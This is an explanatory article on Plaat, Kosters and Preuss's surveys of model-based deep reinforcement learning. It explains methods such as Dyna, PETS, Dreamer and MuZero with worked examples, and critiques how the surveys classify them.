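# Plaat, Kosters and Preuss's surveys of model-based deep reinforcement learning

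## What problem do the surveys address?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, its environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and the agent gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It can use this model to predict the results of actions before taking them, or instead of taking them. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent learns in large neural networks, which can take inputs as complex as camera images.

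Aske Plaat, Walter Kosters and Mike Preuss surveyed methods that combine model-based and deep reinforcement learning. Leiden University's staff profiles list Plaat as professor of data science and head of the Reinforcement Learning Group, and Kosters and Preuss as associate professors of computer science, with Preuss specializing in game AI. Their first survey, *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, appeared as a preprint on 11 August 2020 and was revised on 1 December. It also circulates as *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*. In July 2021 they posted a second preprint, a reworked survey that sorts the methods differently. *Artificial Intelligence Review* published it online on 4 February 2023 as *High-accuracy model-based reinforcement learning, a survey*.

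Both surveys start from the same worry. A model should spare the agent experience, but the agent needs experience to learn the model.

### States, actions and values

Plaat and colleagues set the problem up as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism of the field. In the 2023 article it has five parts:

- a set of states *S*, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function $T_a(s,s')$, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'*;
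- a reward function $R_a(s,s')$, the immediate reward for that transition;
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

The 2020 preprint lists only the first four. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore earlier states and actions.

A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the sum of discounted rewards that the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest value. Adding up whole futures would be laborious, and the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids it by tying each state's value to the values of the states that can come next:

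$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} T_{\pi(s)}(s,s')\,\big[R_{\pi(s)}(s,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

In words: a state is worth the reward of the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads, averaged over the places it might lead. (The 2023 article prints the reward outside the sum, which works only if the action fixes the reward. The form above is the usual one.)

An agent can step left or right along a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and G. Entering G brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step brings 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the policy is always to step right, C has value 1 because the next step enters G. The next step from B brings 0 and leads to C, so B has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Likewise, A has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the floor at C is slippery, so that a step right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent at C, then C's value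 appears on both sides of its equation, V(C) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(C). This gives C a value of about 0.98 and lowers B's value to about 0.88.

The surveys also use the value of an action, Q(*s*, *a*), which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows the policy afterwards. On the dry corridor, stepping left from B is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, while stepping right is worth 0.9. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy only has to pick the action with the largest Q-value.

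An agent that already has the transition and reward functions can work all this out without moving, which is called planning. The simplest planning algorithm in the surveys, value iteration, sweeps through every action in every state to recompute the values, and repeats until they stop changing. On the dry corridor, if all values start at zero and each sweep uses the values from the previous one, value iteration finds C's value in the first sweep, B's in the second and A's in the third.

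### Learning without a model and with one

Usually the agent isn't given those functions and has to learn from environment samples. Each sample records the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state from one real interaction.

A model-free method repeatedly collects samples and uses them to improve the policy or the value estimates, without trying to learn the transition function. Two well-known deep examples are Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates Q-values and learned to play Atari video games from the screen, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. Plaat and colleagues acknowledge that model-free methods have a solid advantage, since a faulty model can mislead a model-based agent and leave it with a worse policy. But model-free methods need a lot of experience, often millions of samples.

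A model-based agent collects samples, trains a transition model and a reward model on them, and then plans with those models to improve its policy. Training these models is ordinary supervised learning, since every sample pairs a state and action with the correct next state and reward. In the 2020 preprint, Plaat and colleagues call this route "convoluted" but argue that it makes better use of samples. They say a model-free method uses a sample once and discards it, whereas a sample that has improved the model helps every time the agent plans.

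That contrast is a little too sharp, because model-free methods can reuse data too. DQN, for example, stores past samples in memory and trains on them repeatedly. But a model can also predict outcomes that no stored sample matches exactly, such as the result of a new sequence of actions. The agent can't undo a real action, but in a model it can try one sequence of actions, return to an earlier state and try another. This helps it escape a policy that is better only than similar policies.

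### Dyna

The idea of mixing the two loops is older than deep learning. Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, presented it under the name Dyna in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990). A shorter paper, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, spells out the inner loop. Slightly rearranged, it runs as follows:

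1. The agent takes an action in the real environment and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It compares the reward plus the discounted value of the next state with the value it had assigned to the state it left. If the outcome beats the estimate, it raises the estimate and makes that action more likely; if the outcome falls short, it does the opposite.
3. It uses the same sample to correct its model of the environment.
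4. It picks a state, chooses an action by its current policy, and takes the reward and next state from the model instead of the environment.
5. It applies the update of step 2 to this imagined sample. After *k* imagined samples it returns to step 1.

Each real sample improves the policy immediately and also improves the model that later generates imagined samples. Plaat and colleagues call this technique imagination.

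Sutton tested Dyna on a 6-by-9 maze with barriers, where the agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With *k* = 0 the agent learned by trial and error alone. With *k* = 10 it improved much faster, and with *k* = 100 it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. We can see why in the corridor, where only the square next to the goal gains any value on the first trip. Without imagination, each further trip extends the known route by about one square. An agent with a model can replay the squares it remembers and carry the value back towards the start during the second trip.

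The same paper has an early example of a model becoming inaccurate. Sutton let three versions of Dyna, all with *k* = 10, learn a short path for 1,000 steps, then blocked it and opened a longer one. The version from the first test collected almost no further reward. The other two, which learned Q-values, found the detour after about 800 steps. When Sutton instead opened a shortcut without blocking the old path, only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut, while the others kept taking the old path.

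These mazes were so small that the agent could visit every square, and Sutton could store the model in a table with an entry for every state and action. Plaat and colleagues consider problems where this is impossible.

### Why the saving can disappear

The surveys call a problem high-dimensional when its input consists of very many numbers. An Atari screen, for example, has 210 by 160 pixels, or 33,600 in all, and no table can hold a row for every possible picture. The agent has to replace the table with a neural network that generalises to pictures it has not seen. A network with enough capacity for that tends to overfit when data are scarce, which means that it reproduces its training samples well but predicts badly elsewhere. The standard remedy is more data, but here the data are environment samples, and the model was supposed to reduce the number of samples needed. In the 2020 preprint,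 Plaat and colleagues describe the demand for samples as "potentially undoing the sample efficiency gains of model-based methods".

Plaat, Kosters and Preuss also state that learning a model first is worthwhile only if the model is easier to learn than the policy and planning is fast. Neither condition is guaranteed. In some tasks a simple policy does well in a world that is very hard to predict, such as a street where the right action is nearly always to brake, whatever the pedestrians do next. Learning a model of the whole scene would then take far more samples than learning the policy.

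Plaat and colleagues warn that planning with an inaccurate model improves the policy little, and that planning with a biased one can make the agent perform worse than a model-free method would. One reason is that the model predicts a next state, then uses that prediction as input for the next one, and so on, forming a chain called a rollout. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, describe how errors grow along this chain and propose a model that predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once.

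As a rough illustration, suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all of the first ten steps right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the chance that it gets all of the first fifty right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. To be as reliable over fifty steps as this model is over ten, a model would need about 99% accuracy per step.

Real predictions are seldom simply right or wrong, and their errors are not independent, because a step that starts from a wrong state inherits the mistake. A textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats errors as distances instead. Let each single prediction be off by at most ε, and let the environment stretch the gap between two nearby states by at most a factor *L* per step. After each step the old gap has grown by up to *L* and a new error of up to ε joins it, so after *H* steps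 the total is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1.1, the limit is about 0.16 after ten steps and about 11.6 after fifty. If *L* is 0.9, so that the environment pulls nearby states together, the total never exceeds 0.1. These are worst-case figures, and many tasks will behave better. But one-step accuracy alone is a poor guide to how far ahead an agent can plan, because small errors matter less in some tasks, such as predicting a pendulum as it settles to rest, than in others, such as predicting a stack of blocks about to topple.

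Planning can worsen the effects of model errors. A planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and some predictions are high only because the model is wrong. The more the agent searches, the more likely it is to find one of these false predictions, a failure that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls model exploitation. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey*, or *World Models* (2026) for short, still lists compounding error among the field's major challenges, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that the known remedies help but none removes it.

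### Known rules and learned models

None of this applies to chess, because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. An agent that has the rules therefore has a perfect model, however far ahead it looks. In the 2020 preprint, Plaat and colleagues put such games in a separate group. Their main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, which combined a neural network with a search through possible moves and taught itself by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a great deal of practice, but the question of whether a model saves real experience hardly arises, because the practice games were simulated from the rules and used only computing time.

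Atari games are a less obvious case. They also have fixed rules, but an agent that receives only the screen has to learn how the images change. However, an emulator produces samples quickly and easily, and model-free methods have done well on Atari by using many of them, so reducing the number of samples there is mostly a way to test methods.

Using fewer samples saves money when the agent controls a robot. Nobody can write down exactly how a particular gripper will slide on a particular cloth, so the agent must learn the transition model, and every sample requires moving a real machine. Plaat and colleagues cite the cost of this interaction and the wear on the robot arm. At ten actions a second, five million samples would take almost six days of continuous movement, not counting the time to reset objects the arm had knocked over.

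## How do the surveyed methods learn a model and plan with it?

AlphaZero plans with the known rules of a game, and it also learns from its own planning.

### AlphaZero: search as a teacher

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop between a neural network and a search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. The search is a form of Monte Carlo Tree Search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising ones most. The loop runs as follows:

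1. From the current position, the program simulates many continuations. At each branching it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to high values so far, and that it has seldom tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of each simulation.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move from the current position. These counts, turned into shares, form a new set of move probabilities, **π**, from which it picks its move.
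3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with an outcome *z*.
4. For the positions in the game, training moves *v* towards *z* and **p** towards **π**. The next games use the updated network.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the error in the predicted outcome. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those from the search, and the third discourages large network weights θ.

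Suppose the network gives three legal moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Over 800 simulations, the program chooses the moves 200, 120 and 480 times, so **π** is 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. The search rates the third move higher than the network did, so training raises its probability from 0.2 towards 0.6. The next search starts from this better estimate and runs fewer simulations on the other two moves.

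The network also keeps the search narrow. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated. In the 2020 preprint, Plaat and colleagues write that self-play also helps because the opponent uses the same network, so it gets stronger as the agent does and the agent's tasks get gradually harder.

### PETS: planning with a model that may be wrong

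An agent with a learned transition model needs a way to tell where that model is unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) proposes probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling (PETS), a method that separates randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to a lack of data.

To capture randomness, each network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state, instead of a single value. For one such number, *s'*, training minimises

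$$\frac{(\mu - s')^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma^2.$$

If the predicted mean is off by 2, the loss is 4 with a variance of 1 and about 2.4 with a variance of 4, so the wider spread gives a lower loss. The narrower spread is better when the mean is off by only 0.1, because the losses are then 0.01 and about 1.4. The network therefore learns to predict a wide spread where outcomes vary widely.

Chua and colleagues point out that this variance is unreliable for inputs unlike the training data, where it can take any value. PETS therefore trains an ensemble of five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. Their predictions tend to diverge more where there is less data.

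The whole method runs like this:

1. The agent acts at random for one trial and records what happens.
2. It trains the five networks on all the data so far.
3. At each time step, it draws many candidate action sequences from a probability distribution.
4. For each sequence, it places 20 imaginary copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling next states from one of the five networks. The sequence's score is its total reward, averaged over the particles.
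5. It shifts the distribution towards the sequences with the highest scores and draws again. This search is known as the cross-entropy method.
6. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, records the real result, and returns to step 3 from the new state. When the trial ends, it returns to step 2.

Taking one action and then planning again is called model-predictive control. It limits how much errors accumulate, since every plan starts from a real state and looks only a short way ahead. The ensemble helps limit the effect of false predictions of high reward. If only one of the five networks wrongly predicts a large reward, and the 20 particles are spread evenly across the networks, the mistake affects four particles.

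Chua and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by replacing them on four simulated control tasks. The ensemble of probabilistic networks did best on all but the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, and a single network that predicted one fixed next state did worst. How the particles were moved forward made little difference, so the gain came mainly from representing the model's uncertainty.

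Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced PILCO, a predecessor of PETS, in 2011. It uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that learn from very few samples and attach an uncertainty to every prediction. According to *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), the uncertainty matters because long rollouts often leave the range of the training data, where a single deterministic model's predictions become essentially arbitrary. But PILCO needs a separate Gaussian process for each state dimension, as *PIPPS* (2019) describes. Chua and colleagues found a related method too slow for their larger tasks because its computation grew with the cube of the number of time steps and the square of the number of state dimensions. The usual Gaussian processes also assume smooth changes, so they suit a swinging pendulum better than a foot hitting the floor.

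Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) keeps the ensemble but, like Dyna, uses it to generate imagined samples and trains a policy on them with a model-free method. Its rollouts start from states the agent has visited and are short, so errors build up over only a few steps. Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced MBPO in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) and found that even single-step rollouts helped considerably. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, imagined samples often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once the model is good enough. MBPO lengthens its rollouts on a schedule during training. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead proposes continuing them only through states where the model's uncertainty is low, since a model can be accurate in one region while it is poor in another.

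### Value Prediction Network: leaving out the picture

PETS receives its state as a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. If the state were a camera image, a model predicting the next state would have to predict every pixel, including those of a moving background that doesn't affect the reward. In *Value Prediction Network*, Oh, Singh and Lee (2017) start from the premise that planning needs only future rewards and values, and ask whether a model could predict those directly.

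Their network has four parts. An encoder turns the image into a compact list of numbers, the abstract state. A transition part takes an abstract state and an action and returns the next abstract state. An outcome part predicts the reward and the discount, and a value part estimates the value of an abstract state. (The discount has to be predicted because an "action" here can be a short course of several steps, which discounts the future more.) Together they give the value of an action:

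$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s').$$

The program looks further ahead by applying the transition part repeatedly. This gives it several estimates of each state's value, which it averages. One comes directly from the value part, and the others add up predicted rewards and then use the value part's estimate for a later state. With a lookahead of two steps, for example, the value of the next state is the average of the direct estimate and the best estimate from one step further on.

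Training uses sequences from the agent's actual experience. The program encodes the first image, feeds in the actions the agent took, and compares the predicted rewards, discounts and values with targets computed from that experience. Training does not compare abstract states with images, so the abstract states can omit whatever does not help these predictions.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a map where an agent had to collect as many goals as possible within a time limit. In one 20-step example, DQN collected five goals, while their network, planning five steps ahead, found the best route and collected six. It also handled randomness in the environment better than a similar network that predicted observations. These results are good support for the premise, though they come from a small environment made for the test.

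Rewards on their own may be too rare to teach the model much. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) argue that predicting rewards should be enough with a large and varied dataset, but that images are likely to add useful information when data is limited. Hafner and colleagues' two systems, PlaNet and Dreamer, therefore learn from images, but they don't have to generate them while planning.

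### PlaNet and Dreamer: two uses for one latent model

PlaNet comes from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. Its central part is a recurrent state-space model, which compresses the agent's history of images and actions into a state with two components:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t).$$

The component *h* is deterministic and works as a memory. The component *s* is random, drawn from a distribution that depends on *h*. In one test task, the cart can roll out of the camera's view, and the agent has to remember where it went. A model with only random states has trouble keeping such information over many steps. If the states are all deterministic, the model can't represent several possible futures, which makes it easier for a planner to exploit its errors. In the experiments of Hafner and colleagues,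 planning worked well only when the model had both components.

During training, an encoder looks at each real image and estimates the current latent state. For the simpler case of a single latent state *s*, training maximises

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}) \,\|\, p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\big] \Big).$$

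The first term is larger when the model can reconstruct the image *o* more accurately from the latent state *s*. In the second, *q* is the encoder's estimate of *s* after receiving the image, *p* is the model's prediction of *s* before receiving it, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. This term trains the model to predict the latent state without the image, as it must during planning. A similar term trains it to predict rewards.

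PlaNet has no policy network and chooses actions by planning, much as PETS does. It draws action sequences from a distribution, scores each by the rewards along one imagined trajectory, refits the distribution to the best sequences and repeats. It then takes the first action, discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the next image. Because it imagines the trajectories in latent space, the agent can compare thousands of sequences at each step.

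Dreamer can use the same recurrent state-space model, but it trains a policy inside the model instead of searching for each action:

1. The agent encodes stretches of its past experience into latent states.
2. From each of these states, its current policy acts for a fixed number of imagined steps, and the model predicts the rewards.
3. A value network estimates the rewards that would follow after the last imagined step.
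4. Dreamer adjusts the policy to increase the estimated total, and adjusts the value network to match it.
5. The policy acts in the real environment, which supplies new data for the model.

Step 4 relies on the model consisting of neural networks. This lets Dreamer calculate how a small change in an imagined action would change all the later states and rewards, and from that, which way to change the policy. Chua and colleagues had tried and failed to train a policy through their PETS models in this way, and suspected that the calculated directions were too chaotic to use.

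Step 3 lets the agent account for rewards beyond the steps it imagines. Suppose a task gives its only reward after 20 steps and the agent imagines 15. A planner that only adds up imagined rewards gets zero for every sequence, so it can't rank them. Dreamer can favor sequences that end in a state with a high value, provided the value network has learned to predict the later reward. When Hafner and colleagues varied the number of imagined steps, the change affected Dreamer's results less than those of PlaNet or a version of Dreamer without a value network.

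Dreamer also needs less computation to choose an action, since its policy gives one without a search. But the agent must train that policy, and it will repeat the policy's mistakes until further training corrects them. PlaNet learns only its model and searches for each action anew.

### Value Iteration Networks: planning inside the network

In all the methods so far, a programmer wrote the planning procedure and the network learned only what that procedure needed. In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built the planning into the network itself.

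Value iteration on a map resembles the operations of a convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images. Each sweep of value iteration computes the value of every action in every square from the rewards and values of nearby squares, then keeps the highest value for each square. A convolutional layer computes a weighted sum over each pixel's neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The layer performs one sweep if it has one output per action and is followed by a step that keeps the largest, and repeating this *K* times performs *K* sweeps.

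The input to these layers is a map of rewards, which another part of the network produces from the picture. This part might learn to assign a high reward to the goal and a negative one to obstacles without being given these values. In the grid experiments, training compared the network's final choice of action with the best action and passed the error back through all the planning steps. This adjusted both the reward map and the weights that represent the transitions, so that together they produced good plans. On new maps, the trained network navigated better than ordinary convolutional networks. Tamar and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to plan and had not just memorised reactions.

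The depth of the network limits how far ahead it can plan. In the grid experiments, each layer passed information only between neighbouring squares, so a goal ten squares away could affect the agent's choice only after about ten layers. In the corridor from the previous section, two layers would give values to C and B but leave A at zero. Tamar and colleagues therefore increased *K* in proportion to the size of the map. The design also assumes that an action has the same effect everywhere, because the transition weights do not vary with position, as *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) notes. That assumption is reasonable on a grid but not for most problems, and few problems come as a small map.

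### MuZero: learning the rules that the search needs

MuZero joins AlphaZero's search to a model that, like the Value Prediction Network, predicts only what planning uses. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide it into three functions:

- The representation function *h* turns past observations into an internal state, $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.
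- The dynamics function *g* takes an internal state and an action and returns a reward and the next internal state, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction function *f* takes an internal state and returns move probabilities and a value, $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

To choose a move, MuZero applies *h* once and then searches as AlphaZero does, with *g* in place of the rules. The internal states only have to lead to the right rewards, values and moves, so they don't have to resemble the real ones.

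The simplest search looks one step ahead. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the agent can take action A or B. For A, the dynamics function predicts a reward of 1 and the prediction function gives the next state a value of 2, so A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. For B, the predicted reward is 0 and the next value is 4, so B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The agent chooses B, although A has the higher immediate reward. B is worth more only if its predicted next value is above about 3.1, so a moderate error in that number could reverse the choice. The full search reduces this risk by looking further down both branches.

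For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first situation and applies the dynamics function along the actions that the agent really took, for *K* = 5 steps. At every step it compares three predictions with what happened:

$$\text{loss} = c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(L^{k}_{\text{reward}} + L^{k}_{\text{value}} + L^{k}_{\text{policy}}\big).$$

The reward term compares the predicted reward *r* with the observed reward *u*. The value term compares the predicted value *v* with a target *z*. In board games, *z* is the final result; in Atari, it is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The policy term compares the predicted move probabilities **p** with **π**, the share of search visits each move received, as in AlphaZero. Training uses an error at the fifth step to correct all five applications of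 the dynamics function, which prepares the model to be applied repeatedly during search.

However, MuZero is less end-to-end than a Value Iteration Network. Training adjusts the three functions together, but the search is hand-written code that runs outside the network, as Plaat and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 article. The dynamics function also predicts a single next state for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left random environments to later work.

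They also tested how MuZero's play changes with the amount of search. In Go, MuZero matched a search that used the true rules, even with ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. Even with one simulation, when the policy alone chose the action, MuZero played well. More search during training made a large difference in Ms. Pacman, the game they examined, so in Atari the search seems to matter more for producing training targets than for choosing the next action.

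## How do the surveys classify the methods, and who cites them?

PlaNet could be grouped with PETS, which plans in much the same way, or with Dreamer, which also has a latent model. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss have classified such methods twice, using different criteria each time.

### The 2020 classification

In the 2020 preprint, Plaat and colleagues sort the methods by how much the agent has to learn:

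- **Explicit planning on given transitions.** The rules of the problem supply the transition model, and a hand-written algorithm plans with it. AlphaZero belongs here.
- **Explicit planning on learned transitions.** The agent learns the model from samples, but the planning algorithm is still hand-written. PETS, MBPO, the Value Prediction Network, PlaNet and Dreamer belong here.
- **End-to-end learning of planning and transitions.** A neural network learns the model and also carries out the planning steps. Plaat and colleagues put Value Iteration Networks and MuZero here.

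Two further features, hybrid imagination and latent models, occur across these approaches. Hybrid imagination is Dyna's use of real samples to train both the policy and the model. Latent models, in the preprint's definition, split the transition model into several smaller, specialised networks. Of the 29 methods in the overview table, 15 are marked for hybrid imagination and 11 for latent models.

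The reasons for the marks are not always clear. Dreamer is not marked for hybrid imagination, although the same table lists its planning method as "Imagine", probably because its policy learns only from imagined steps, while the real steps train the model. Value Iteration Networks are marked for hybrid imagination, even though they generate no imagined samples to add to the real ones.

Four methods plan with given rules: AlphaZero, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, Expert Iteration (which plays the board game Hex) and a solver for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Plaat and colleagues are interested in how these methods use curriculum learning, or practising on easy tasks before hard ones. Self-play provides such a curriculum automatically. Sokoban has no opponent, so the solver's developers made simpler puzzles out of hard ones and trained the solver on those first. Plaat and colleagues then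 present MuZero as a return to self-play, this time without being given the rules.

This order gives the survey a clear narrative, but it groups the methods unevenly. Seventeen of the 29 methods learn their transitions and plan explicitly, and they range from Gaussian processes for a pendulum to video prediction for a robot arm. Readers can tell little from this grouping about how a method handles an inaccurate model, which is the problem the survey was written to study.

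### The 2023 grid

In their 2023 article, Plaat and colleagues ask how a method can learn an accurate model from few samples, and how it can plan with a model that is still partly wrong.

Plaat, Kosters and Preuss classify methods by how they learn and how they plan, which gives a grid of nine cells. The learning categories are probabilistic inference (statistical techniques such as PILCO's Gaussian processes), ensembles and latent models. The planning categories are trajectory rollouts (usually short ones), model-predictive control, and end-to-end learning and planning.

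The table below classifies five methods under both schemes. SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning) learns a model that predicts the frames of Atari games, then uses PPO to train a policy inside that model.

| Method | 2020: approach | 2020: planning | 2020: cross-cutting features | 2023: learning | 2023: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Given transitions | Tree search | None | Not in the grid | Not in the grid |
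| PETS | Learned transitions | Model-predictive control | None | Ensemble | Model-predictive control |
| MBPO | Learned transitions | Short rollouts | Imagination | Ensemble | Rollouts |
| SimPLe | Learned transitions | Model-predictive control | Imagination, latent | Latent | Rollouts |
| MuZero | End-to-end | Tree search | Latent | Latent | End-to-end |

AlphaZero and the three other methods with given rules are no longer in the grid, because neither question applies to an agent that has the exact rules. The article still discusses AlphaZero, but mainly as the forerunner of MuZero. Curriculum learning, which the 2020 abstract called one of the most promising research directions, is no longer on the five-item research agenda.

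Plaat and colleagues also drop one method with a learned model, Generative Adversarial Tree Search (GATS). It combined a model of Atari games with Monte Carlo Tree Search and did no better than DQN. They do not explain why they left it out, but GATS would have been hard to place because the grid has no row for tree search. Removing these five methods and adding a second version of Dreamer brings the list to 25.

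Latent models gain the most prominence from the change. In 2020 they were marked only in a side column, but now they are one of the three ways to learn a model. Their definition has also shifted, from splitting the model into specialised networks to compressing the input. The new definition suits the article's question better, since a smaller input should let the agent learn from fewer samples.

Hybrid imagination moves to the background chapter, so the grid no longer separates two different uses of a model. The row for rollouts now holds both Dreamer, which uses imagined steps to train a policy in advance, and the Value Prediction Network, which looks ahead each time it chooses an action. The two methods need different amounts of computation when the agent acts.

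The grid's rows and columns are also less independent than the layout suggests. All eight end-to-end methods are in the latent column, and two cells are empty because none of these methods uses probabilistic inference or an ensemble. Plaat and colleagues widened the latent column to "Latent Models/CNN" to include Value Iteration Networks and two similar designs, although a convolutional neural network (CNN) is a type of network, not a remedy for scarce data.

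### Hard cases

MuZero is the most important of the doubtful placements. Plaat and colleagues write that end-to-end methods break the "hand-written planning barrier". They call MuZero a "fully differentiable" version of AlphaZero, which would mean that training could pass errors back through the search. Yet a few sentences later they acknowledge that the search is separate and hand-written. Their overview table lists MuZero's planning method as both end-to-end and Monte Carlo tree search ("e2e/MCTS").

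Plaat and colleagues class MuZero as end-to-end but put the Value Prediction Network under rollouts. According to the article, end-to-end training cures a mismatch, because programmers usually train a model to predict one step and then use it to plan over many. MuZero's five-step training does address this, which supports calling it end-to-end, but the Value Prediction Network also trains on sequences of several steps. Either both methods count as end-to-end because they train over several steps, or neither does because the network hasn't replaced the hand-written planner.

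The choice affects what the grid seems to show. In a separate table, the article sorts methods by the size of the tasks they have handled. MuZero is the only end-to-end method listed under large, high-dimensional tasks, and the other seven are listed under small ones. Plaat and colleagues do say in the text that scaling up end-to-end methods remains an open question.

World Model, a system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that learned a car-racing game, fits the end-to-end row even less well. In the 2020 preprint's description, a vision network trains without rewards, a memory network learns to predict what comes next, and an evolutionary algorithm tunes a small controller. The preprint doesn't describe any step that passes errors from the controller back to the model. The 2023 article itself discusses the system under latent models, not in its section on end-to-end planning.

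Plaat, Kosters and Preuss classified SimPLe under model-predictive control in 2020 and under rollouts in 2023. The later classification is correct, because SimPLe's agent follows its trained policy instead of replanning after every action. But in the 2023 article's section on model-predictive control, they still cite SimPLe as an example of combining that technique with latent models.

The tables and the section on ensembles correctly list MBPO as an ensemble method. But the article's discussion of results on simulated robots groups it with PlaNet and Dreamer and credits all three with "using latent models to reduce the dimensionality". MBPO doesn't compress its input in this way. Because the passage concerns the harder robot tasks, the mistake credits latent models with another success there that belongs to ensembles. The table of task sizes doesn't correct this, since it leaves MBPO out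 and lists ensembles only under small tasks.

A reader can correct most of these cases and still use the grid. It suits methods such as PETS and PlaNet, which pair a recognisable kind of model with a separate planner. The grid is less reliable for counting which techniques succeed on large problems, because a few doubtful placements can change the result.

### A different division by Moerland and colleagues

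Plaat also co-wrote another survey that is easy to confuse with these, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020). It covers the combination of planning and learning in general, including methods that store everything in tables. The final version appeared in *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* on 4 January 2023, a month before the article by Plaat, Kosters and Preuss.

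Moerland and colleagues begin with definitions. A model, whether learned or given, is reversible access to the environment's dynamics, which lets the agent undo its actions. A global solution is a policy or value function that covers all states, in contrast to a plan for the current situation that the agent later discards. Model-based reinforcement learning, by their definition, uses a model and also stores a global solution. They then distinguish three combinations:

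| Combination | Learns a model | Learns a policy or value function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based reinforcement learning with a known model | No | Yes | AlphaZero |
| Model-based reinforcement learning with a learned model | Yes | Yes | Dyna |
| Planning over a learned model | Yes | No | Embed to Control |

AlphaZero therefore counts fully as model-based reinforcement learning. The survey also covers Embed to Control, which learns a latent model from images and uses it to plan each action, but does not count it fully as model-based reinforcement learning. Moerland and colleagues name model-predictive control as the leading example of planning over a learned model and cite PETS as one instance. Their definition thus excludes a method that Plaat and colleagues treat as a central example of model-based reinforcement learning. It would also exclude PlaNet, which has no policy or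 value network either.

The distinction between known and learned models is partly a matter of wording, but it also has a practical basis. Moerland and colleagues point out that an agent with a known model can ignore model uncertainty and focus on how good its policy eventually becomes. The 2020 preprint treated the two cases separately, and the 2023 grid covers only learned models.

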